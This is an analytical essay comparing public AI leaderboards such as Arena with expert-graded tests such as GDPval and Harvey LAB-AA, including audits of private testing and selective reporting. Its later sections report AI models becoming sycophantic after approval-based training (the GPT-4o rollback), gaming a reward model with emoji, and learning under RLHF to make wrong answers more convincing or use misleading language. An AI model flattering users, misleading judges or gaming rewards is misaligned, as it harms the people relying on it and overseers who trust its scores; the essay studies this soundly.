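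A deliverable can cover everything the client asked for and still contain something false. Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, built a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs as Harvey LAB-AA. It has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. In one public example, the model must review a set of contracts for a company acquisition and report which ones a change of owner would affect.

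Three AI graders check every item on a list of requirements. The main score is the average share of graders who find that a deliverable meets all of them. According to Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the current version also compares each deliverable with the source documents. A material hallucination, meaning an invented or false statement that would mislead a reader on an important point, reduces the score for that task to zero.

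| Model | Place | Main score | Requirements met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 1 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 2 | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 4 | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 10 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 13 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Muse Spark 1.3 met more requirements than any other model in the top fifteen, but it also had more material hallucinations than any other and ranked tenth on the main score. Across all fifteen models, the rank correlation (tau) between the main score and the share of requirements met is about 0.52, so the two rankings are related but clearly different.

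The main scores are low partly because a model fails a task if it misses a single requirement. On a task with 50 independent requirements, a model that met each one 96 per cent of the time would meet them all only 13 per cent of the time.

Artificial Analysis added the hallucination check because Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations strongly influenced which work lawyers preferred. This is evidence that experts judge substance, at least when they find errors.

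Expert-built tests also rank models differently from one another. OpenAI's models take the top three places on Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, but none is in the top fifteen on AA-Briefcase. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads AA-Briefcase but is outside the top fifteen on Harvey LAB-AA. The two tests have different tasks and scoring rules, so there is no single professional ranking for Arena to differ from.

### What graders cannot judge from a deliverable

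GDPval graders see the finished work but not the conversation that would normally shape it. They considered 89 per cent of the public tasks well specified, so the models rarely had to work out what the client wanted. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the detail helps by removing information such as where to find data and how to format the result, which cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length on average. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests.

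A model that is good at guessing what a short request means gains votes on Arena but has little chance to use that skill in GDPval. OpenAI acknowledges that allowing only one attempt leaves out work in which a model would build up context or improve over several drafts. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on specialised company software, on knowledge that professionals rarely write down, or on talking to colleagues.

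The win-or-tie rate also leaves out the time spent checking the work. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the human experts if its output needed no review. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a professional who reviews GPT-5's deliverable, and redoes the whole job if it isn't good enough, would be only 1.12 times faster than one working without the model.

Most importantly, nobody uses the deliverables. A technician can compare two stage plans on paper, but the venue's crew might not find a missing cable until they build the stage. AA-Briefcase has more realistic files, but no client and no feedback during the work. In a real project, a wrong forecast in the first week could ruin the board presentation in the sixth. In AA-Briefcase, every model starts each task from scratch, and later tasks may come with standard reference files instead of the model's own earlier work.

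## Audits of private testing and selective reporting

Both rankings depend on which models developers submit and which results they publish. A company that tests 27 versions of a model and releases the one with the best score has an advantage over a company that submits only one, even if the two build equally good models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how this and other practices affected Arena. The audit covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard. They started the project after noticing that one of those models, Aya Expanse, rarely appeared in Arena's comparisons.

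"The Leaderboard Illusion" analyzed roughly 2 million votes, most of them from Arena's public releases, which leave out private models. To find private models, the researchers collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model kept naming the same company, the researchers attributed it to that company. Models can be wrong about their origins, so the counts of private models are estimates.

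### Meta's 27 private models

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta in March 2025, shortly before the company released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images. Reka, a small start-up, had one private model, and academic labs had none. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

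Arena confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, and it did not dispute the count of 27 in its point-by-point reply to the audit. Private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* mentions more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public models.

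The two sides disagree about whether the practice was secret and whether every developer could use it. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy that only a few companies knew about. Arena replies that it published its rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues report only four from Cohere between January and March, all submitted for the audit's own experiments. Arena's count includes image models and runs to a later date, which may explain the difference.

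Arena and the audit are each partly right about secrecy. Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, so the earlier rules presumably allowed private tests without saying so explicitly. It is harder to establish who knew this was allowed. The absence of academic labs from private testing fits the audit's account, but academic labs are also less likely to have a dozen versions of a chatbot ready for release.

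Arena also pointed out in its defense that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this doesn't address the main problem, which is that a company can still use the scores to choose which model to release.

### How much the best of several scores exceeds the truth

An Arena score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it will usually be somewhat too high or too low. If a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model, the copies' scores will differ by chance, and the highest will probably be well above the model's true strength.

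If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected excess is a fixed multiple of their standard deviation:

expected best score = true score + multiple × noise

| Identical variants tested | Multiple | Excess with 10 points of noise | Excess with 6.1 points of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 12 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 14 |

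Both noise levels are realistic. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had a margin of ±10 points with 4,255 votes, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so the standard deviation would be about 6.1 points with 3,000 votes and 10 points with 1,100. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of the leaderboard from earlier in the year, lists a margin of ±6 at about 12,000 votes, which fits this pattern. Arena's current rules require at least 1,000 votes, so a completed test should have at most about 10 points of noise.

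If a developer publishes only the best score from 27 variants, and each score has 10 points of noise, luck alone adds about 20 points. Arena's first and tenth models were 26 points apart in late November 2026, and an extra 20 points would have moved the tenth up to second. But a model with a 20-point lead wins only 53 per cent of decisive votes.

Singh and colleagues' own simulation gives larger gains, but they report them inconsistently. In one place they write that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. By the formula above, those gains would require standard deviations of 65 and 27 points respectively, both far more than the noise in a completed test.

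Arena made a similar objection in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. It said that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose spread the authors had chosen, and did not use the Bradley–Terry model. The paper now describes simulated battles and Bradley–Terry scores, so the authors may have revised the simulation and left the older figure in the summary. Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The table gives 14 for that case, so Arena's estimate is plausible for a test of that length.

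### Two copies of the same model

In March 2025, as part of the audit, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B to the live site without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

Arena correctly replied that the error margins overlap, so the scores don't show a real difference. Each score had a margin of about ±21 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 15, so a difference of 17 could easily be due to chance. But the charge doesn't depend on a real difference, because a developer who can keep the better of two scores benefits from chance variation.

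The authors then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them. That difference is about 2.2 times the expected noise, so voters probably did like one version more than the other.

### What fresh votes remove

Luck in one set of votes doesn't carry over to the next. If Arena combines the votes from private testing with new ones, the excess shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total:

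remaining excess = original excess × old votes / (old votes + new votes)

A model that gained 20 points by luck over 1,100 votes would keep about 10 of them after 1,100 more votes, or about 5 after 3,000 more. If Arena discarded the old votes, the expected gain from luck would immediately fall to zero. Arena has done this for at least one model. According to its changelog, in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on the code, vision, document and search boards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

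Collecting more votes does not remove real differences between variants. Suppose the true strengths of 27 versions of a model have a standard deviation of 15 points, and noise with a standard deviation of 10 points is added to their scores. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²), or about 18 points, and the best one should be about 36 points above the average. Real differences account for 225/325 of the variance, or 69 per cent, so about 25 of those points are real and 11 are luck. In a fresh set of votes, that version's lead over the average would shrink to about 25 points.

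Arena sees nothing wrong with developers using private tests to find their best model, and says in its technical note that helping them do so is part of a benchmark's job. In its FAQ, Arena describes this as a benefit of codenamed testing, because voters can influence which models "move forward".

The version that wins is the one Arena's voters prefer, which may not be the best at professional work. Suppose that across the 27 versions, the correlation between strength on Arena and quality of office work is 0.2. The chosen version would be about 1.7 standard deviations above average on Arena but only 0.3 at office work. Selection would have raised its Arena rank much more than its GDPval rank, and collecting new votes would not close that gap.

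Selective reporting could matter at the top of the November ranking, where Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 by 20 points. Arena's rules don't require developers to disclose how many variants they tested, so outsiders can't tell how much of any lead comes from picking the variant that scored best.

### Unequal exposure and access to data

Singh and colleagues found that some companies' models appeared far more often than others'. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 per cent of a day's battles, compared with at most 22 per cent for xAI, 17.9 per cent for Meta and 3.3 per cent for Reka. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors, and that large labs often have several of the best models.

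More battles make a model's score more precise but don't automatically raise it, and Arena says it reweights votes so that the frequency of battles doesn't bias the result. More battles also give developers more data. A company that runs its own model receives every request Arena sends to it, whereas a company whose model runs on someone else's servers could often get only public data or a 20 per cent sample. Private variants increase the amount of data a company receives. When Cohere had three variants on the site instead of one, the share of requests it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

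Old requests are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent reappeared word for word in January 2025. The audit also found that training on Arena data improved a model's score on a test built from Arena requests, though Arena objects that an AI model, not voters, judged the answers.

Part of the dispute over who received the data is about definitions. Arena objected to a claim that open-source models accounted for 8.8 per cent, and put the share of open models at 40.9 per cent. The paper's current figure of 8.9 per cent covers only fully open-source models. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, whose parameters anyone can download, account for another 29.7 per cent in the paper, bringing the total to 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's figure. Even so, Google and OpenAI alone received an estimated 39.6 per cent.

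### Models removed without notice

Of the 243 public models in the audit, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, but Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. The removals affected 80 per cent of proprietary models, 87.8 per cent of open-weight models and 89 per cent of fully open-source models. The gap between these groups is small compared with the overall rate, so the lack of notice is the stronger complaint. Arena did not contest the count and promised to mark retired models clearly.

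Removing a model can distort the scores of those that remain. The scores of models that were never matched against each other are comparable only if the mix of requests stays much the same. That mix changed on Arena, where the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of retiring a model, using four invented models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90 per cent of the time on the first task but 20 per cent on the second. The first 1,000 battles used mostly the first task, and the next 1,000 gradually shifted to the second. When D was retired halfway through, its record came almost entirely from the first task, which it was bad at. D then ranked too low and B too high, compared with a simulation in which D stayed.

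This example uses extreme win rates, so it shows how the distortion arises but not how large it was on Arena. The distortion should matter most for old models that no longer compete, and the six leading models in the November comparison are all recent.

### Rules that have changed since the audit

The audit ended with five recommendations. Arena has fully adopted one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in 2026 |
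|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Not adopted; private results go to the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Not adopted; several are allowed if the site has capacity |
| Remove the same share of proprietary and open models | Not adopted |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances, with exceptions |
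| List every removed model | Adopted |

The list of retired models dates from 15 June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. The policy allows all developers to test several variants before release. LMArena also promised in the policy to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that others could reproduce it.

Later rules deal more directly with selection by luck. In its reply to the audit, Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) extends the label to any model tested anonymously before release, but replaces the 2,000 votes with "enough fresh votes", so outsiders can't easily check whether Arena follows the rule.

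Arena also tightened the rules for models ranked before their official release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This rule addresses a company entering one model and releasing another, but not a company choosing among 27 variants.

The rules still allow up to 80 per cent of battles to include a private model. They require at least one public model in every battle and two in at least 20 per cent of battles. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these limits and still allows several variants to be tested privately.

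### Fake votes

Anyone can vote on Arena, so someone could try to push a model up or down with dishonest votes. Singh and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people could identify anonymous models from their answers and manipulate rankings at low cost, though they did not test this themselves. They add that Arena tells developers when testing starts and which codename their model has, which could make manipulation easier.

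New models are the most exposed to dishonest votes, because each vote counts for more when there are few of them. A small change in score can also change a model's rank, as when Kimi K3.1 Pro rose two places in November by gaining one point. In such a case, a few dishonest votes could change the ranking without changing the general picture of which models are strong.

Arena's reported defences include a check for bots, limits on votes from one internet address, and screening for suspicious users. In 2025 it was also planning statistical checks and optional accounts. These measures make large-scale manipulation harder, but the number of dishonest votes that still get through is unknown. GDPval is less open to this kind of attack because OpenAI selects the graders and assigns their work.

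### Arena's customers

Arena began as a university research project and now earns money from the companies it ranks. In September 2025, LMArena launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed results from its voters. LMArena (2026) said in January that it worked with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and that its annualised revenue had passed $30 million. By June the figure was $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). Customers pay based on usage.

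LMArena defends its neutrality by saying it evaluates every model by the same method, "with no preferential treatment", whatever its commercial interest. It also promises to keep the leaderboard free and to offer flexible pricing to open-weight developers and non-profit institutions. When it raised another $200 million in October 2026, it said it filled the need for a neutral third party, according to Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*.

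The audit predates the paid service, so it can't show whether paying customers receive better treatment. LMArena has a strong reason to avoid open favouritism, since its rankings would be worth little if people stopped trusting them. But customers can benefit even without favouritism. LMArena says labs use its evaluations to improve their models for "user preferences", and a model that fits those preferences better should also get more votes on the public site.

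The service may also make reform less attractive to LMArena. The company's commitments for the service cover models awaiting release, so it may be selling private testing as part of the service. If so, a strict limit on private variants would reduce its revenue.

Some of Arena's critics have commercial interests. Cohere competes with the developers that its researchers accused of gaining an unfair advantage. Arena's chief executive has said that Surge AI, which has criticized Arena's votes, competes with Arena for customers. These interests don't make the criticism wrong. Arena conceded enough of the audit's points to change several rules, and the best-of-N calculation gives the same result whoever does it.

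### The same problems in GDPval

OpenAI has an even more direct conflict of interest, because it created GDPval and tests its own models on it. It chose the occupations, set the grading rules and decided which tools each model could use. Those choices are reasonable places to check for favouritism.

So far, writing a benchmark doesn't seem to guarantee success on it. OpenAI's first GDPval paper ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ahead of GPT-5. In November 2026, the top six entries in Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA included no OpenAI model. GDPval-AA has a different conflict of interest, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic grade the work and the ranking includes models from the same companies.

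Selective reporting is also possible with GDPval. OpenAI presents many of its GDPval results in announcements of new models, where it decides which scores and competitors to include. Any developer can run the 220 public tasks in private and withhold poor results. This is much like withdrawing a private variant from Arena, except that the developer doesn't need a website's agreement. Independent rankings such as GDPval-AA limit the problem for released models but can't show how many versions a developer tried before release.

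Best-of-N selection with human graders would be slow and expensive, and luck would inflate the selected score less. Given the margins of error estimated earlier for a model near 50 per cent, the best of ten equally good versions would score at most about 4 percentage points too high. A developer could test far more versions with a model grader, but would then be selecting for that grader's preferences as well as for good work.

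GDPval's fixed set of 220 tasks is a bigger weakness. Arena receives new requests every day, though some are repeats. A developer could train a model on GDPval's tasks or close imitations of them, or adjust the model's instructions until the deliverables improve. New graders can remove luck from a GDPval score, but they would not remove this advantage because they would still judge work on the same tasks.

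The clearest evidence of tuning is an OpenAI experiment in which changing the prompt raised GPT-5's GDPval result by 5 percentage points. OpenAI disclosed this, and much of the prompt was sensible advice for any office task. The experiment shows that a developer can raise its GDPval result without training a new model, but not that anyone has done so in a way that fails to carry over to other work.

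A large drop on a similar test could be a sign that a developer tuned its model to the public tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits that pattern because it did worse in AA-Briefcase than in GDPval-AA, but the drop has other plausible explanations, so it isn't evidence that Moonshot AI did this.

It is unknown whether any developer has trained on the public tasks. OpenAI could investigate, because it kept the other 1,100 tasks private. Professionals could grade each leading model on a sample of the private tasks and on the public tasks from the same occupations. If one model's lead over the others were much smaller on the private tasks, tuning to the public tasks would be a likely explanation.

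## Models trained to win user approval

A developer who picks the best of several finished versions can only use the differences that already exist between them, while training can create new ones. A company can use Arena requests or ratings from its own users to train a model to give answers that people like more, and experts may or may not like those answers more too.

### Training on Arena data

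Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale as part of their audit. They fine-tuned a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters, which means they trained it further on selected examples. They did three runs with the same length and settings, but varied the share of examples that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

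They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena, and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. They also ran each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in school and university subjects.

| Share of Arena data | Simulated win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
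| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise in win rate equals about 200 rating points under the Bradley–Terry formula, and three quarters of that gain came with the first 30 per cent of Arena data. The MMLU score fell slightly, but it fell more in the middle run than in the run with the most Arena data, so knowledge did not decline steadily as Arena data increased.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the gains may be overfitting, meaning that the model learned the peculiarities of one test. A more charitable explanation is that training on the requests people send to Arena may make a model better at answering such requests, though it is unlikely to teach the model anatomy or law. The experiment did not test professional work, so it cannot show whether the model would have got better or worse at it.

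### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025. Its announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second on Arena, but Meta released a different one.

According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), testers soon noticed that Maverick performed differently on Arena than elsewhere. Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which the model's answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then tested the public version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

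Meta's explanations changed over time. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, blamed the reported uneven quality on unstable early implementations. According to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*, he also denied that Meta had trained on test sets. That denial doesn't settle whether Meta tuned Llama 4 to win Arena votes, because a company can learn what voters like without seeing their future requests.

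A few weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg said in a podcast interview that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. Willison excerpts the interview in *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

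Style control, which adjusts rankings for length and formatting, would not have exposed the tuning. It lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth, while the public version ranked 32nd. Much of the advantage must have come from something else, such as tone or better chat answers.

A rank of 32nd also makes the public version look worse than it was. The Decoder pointed out that many scores on the list were close together, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Maverick scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Artificial Analysis's index of seven standard tests. The tuning clearly won votes, but its effect on the quality of professional work is unknown because Meta kept the experimental version to itself and there is no independent test of it.

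### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI recorded both users' and experts' opinions of a GPT-4o update in the same month. The update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers on things such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring answers. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

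Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who received it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, seemed to like it. But a few of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced model designers who spend time with each new version, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly name sycophancy, for which OpenAI had no release test.

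Some experts had misgivings about an OpenAI update that users liked. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this "the wrong call".

- **24–25 April 2025:** OpenAI released the update to all users.
- **27 April:** It concluded that the model's behaviour was not good enough, and changed the model's standing instructions late that night.
- **28 April:** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
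- **2 May:** It published its full account.

OpenAI also changed its release rules so that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination can block a launch. It committed to acting on expert testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good, and it added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates.

This is the closest recorded case of user approval and expert judgement diverging within one model update. Users and experts tried the same candidate before its release and reacted differently, and OpenAI had to choose which reaction to trust. By contrast, Arena and GDPval-AA use different judges and tasks, and there was no expert verdict on the experimental version of Maverick. The added reward signal is a plausible cause of the divergence.

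The case is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. OpenAI published no figures, and its testers were specialists in model behaviour, not accountants or lawyers grading work. The update also included newer training data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users may also have changed their minds. Their feedback was among the evidence OpenAI reviewed in the days after release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The conflict may therefore have been partly between first impressions, which Arena votes also record, and longer experience.

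### Heart emojis and helpfulness

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a better-controlled test on Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three received the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, and two also received a reward for answers that users were likely to mark with a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. The researchers then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million requests.

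| Weight on Love Reactions | Love Reactions per million answers | Helpfulness score against baseline | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score fell as the hearts increased. It came from an AI model trained on expert annotators' preferences, so it is a proxy for expert judgement, much like a model grader's score.

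People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one in the training data, so the model learned to say goodbye. In one conversation, the version trained with the strongest heart reward kept saying farewell to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their answers became more cheerful but barely changed in length, so a correction for length would not have accounted for the difference.

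The paper's introduction describes a gain of up to 28 per cent "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with the 28 per cent gain scored 16 per cent lower on helpfulness than the baseline. This doesn't prove that the training made the model less helpful than it was at the start. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together. The baseline was trained only for helpfulness and safety, while the other two versions' training was divided among three goals, so they could have become more helpful and still scored below the baseline.

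### Chatbots trained for engagement

Meta has also trained models to keep people talking. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released publicly increased engagement in week-long randomised tests.

The paper compares version 7, the last one before the public launch, with the Llama model it was built from. Version 7 scored lower on all eight standard benchmarks. The Llama model scored 83.6 per cent on MMLU and 68.0 per cent on a difficult mathematics test, while version 7 scored 79.5 and 50.5 per cent. But the models became much better at staying in character. Version 2 violated its character's instructions in 26.6 per cent of cases, and version 8 did so in 5.8 per cent.

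It is hard to know how much of the decline in mathematical ability came from training for engagement. A model can lose skills whenever developers train it at length on something else, and Nie and colleagues had no comparison model that was trained the same amount for a different purpose.

Version 12 shows that this kind of training can fail even at its own goal. Meta guided the training with a reward model, an AI model that predicts which answers people will prefer. On conversations from real users, the reward model rated version 12 higher in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65 per cent. But when people used version 12, the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. It had learned to score well with the reward model, partly by using many more emoji. Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

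### When judges can't check the answer

For anyone who relies on votes, convincing mistakes are a bigger problem than goodbyes and emoji, which are easy to spot. Researchers disagree about whether training on approval produces such mistakes.

The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to earn high scores from the reward model. Wen and colleagues applied RLHF to models that answered questions about long stories or wrote computer programs. Human judges then had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

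The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted as correct rose by 24.1 per cent for the stories and 18.3 per cent for the programs.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-ran the story experiment and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from the text. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. In the re-run, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

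They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. This time, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, where guessing would score 50. When they hid the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to the level of guessing, so training no longer improved the answers but didn't make them worse.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the study's three set-ups and did not repeat the test with human judges, but they found that the programming experiment had also cut off about a third of its problems. The original figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, in which developers would try to give the reward model enough information.

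Public votes may be closer to the flawed experiment, in which the reward model was not given the story. A tenant who asks about housing law and cannot check the reply is in much the same position. Someone who asks for a web page can at least open it and click the buttons, so training on votes should improve quality more reliably where voters can test the result.

Approval and misleading language can also increase together. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. On Marketplace, one of the study's benchmarks, four kinds of misleading language became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

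### When training rewards agreement

Agreeing with a user's mistake is a useful case to study, because an answer that endorses a mistake cannot also correct it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes such answers more common. For light training, the rule is approximately:

change in agreement = training strength × covariance of agreement and reward

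Light training makes a model agree with users more if agreeing answers receive higher rewards on average than correcting ones (a positive covariance between agreement and reward), and less if they receive lower rewards. With heavy training, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can increase agreement even if agreeing answers receive lower rewards on average.

The effect of training also depends on how the model behaved beforehand. Suppose all answers that agree with a user's mistake earn the same reward, all answers that correct it earn a slightly lower one, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.7. A model that agreed with mistakes 20 per cent of the time before training would then do so 40 per cent of the time, while a model that knew the subject well and agreed only 1 per cent of the time would rise to just under 3 per cent.

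Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with users, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement with the mistake more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

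Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who writes a request also rates the answers, since that person may believe the mistake in the request. Arena votes and ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings both work this way, but GDPval's graders judge answers to requests that other people wrote. An arena could test this conjecture by having other people vote on a sample of the same battles.

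### Approval as quality plus appeal

A small model helps explain why training or selecting for approval sometimes improves quality and sometimes doesn't:

approval = quality + appeal

Quality here means what an expert with time to check the work would value. Appeal means everything else that wins votes, such as flattery or a confident tone. The division is artificial, because good presentation can be part of the job, but it simplifies the arithmetic.

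Suppose a developer makes 27 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest approval. With enough votes to ignore noise, and normally distributed differences, the winner should be about two standard deviations above average in approval. Its expected change in quality, compared with the average version, is:

change in quality = 2 × (Q² + rQA) / √(Q² + A² + 2rQA)

Q and A are the standard deviations of quality and appeal across the versions, and r is the correlation between them.

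| Q | A | r | Change in approval | Change in quality | Change in appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | +28 | +14 | +14 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | +45 | +9 | +36 |
| 10 | 10 | −0.5 | +20 | +10 | +10 |
| 10 | 20 | −0.5 | +35 | 0 | +35 |
| 10 | 20 | −0.8 | +27 | −9 | +36 |

If quality and appeal are unrelated, choosing by approval still raises quality, but by less when appeal varies more. Quality falls only when r is below −Q/A, which requires that more appealing versions tend to be worse and that appeal varies more than quality.

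Adding emoji reduces accuracy very little, so r may be near zero for emoji. It could be strongly negative for agreeing with users' mistakes, which directly lowers quality. The second requirement is probably easier to meet late in development, when a company is comparing versions of one model that have similar ability but differ in manner.

The formula assumes that voters notice every difference in quality. If they notice only half of each difference, approval becomes appeal plus half of quality, and quality starts to fall once r is below −Q/2A. The 10-point gain in quality in the third row of the table would fall to zero. As in the tenant example, errors that voters can't see don't count against an appealing answer.

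Choosing by approval can also produce a lower-quality model than choosing by expert grades, even when quality rises. Suppose a rival to the company in the second row has 27 versions with the same spread but chooses by expert grades. Its model should gain 20 points of quality and no appeal, so its approval also rises by 20. The first company's model then leads by 25 points in approval and trails by 11 in quality, though each model is better than its company's average version. In Meta's heart experiment, all three versions may likewise have become more helpful, with the baseline improving the most.

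## Whether the gap has widened since 2025

One comparison from November 2026 can't show whether public approval is drifting away from expert judgement, but earlier leaderboards allow a short, rough series of comparisons.

### Four comparisons from October 2025 to November 2026

Tau depends heavily on which models are included, so the series selects them the same way for each date. It takes the five models ranked highest on Arena among those that had a result in GDPval or GDPval-AA, and counts each model once.

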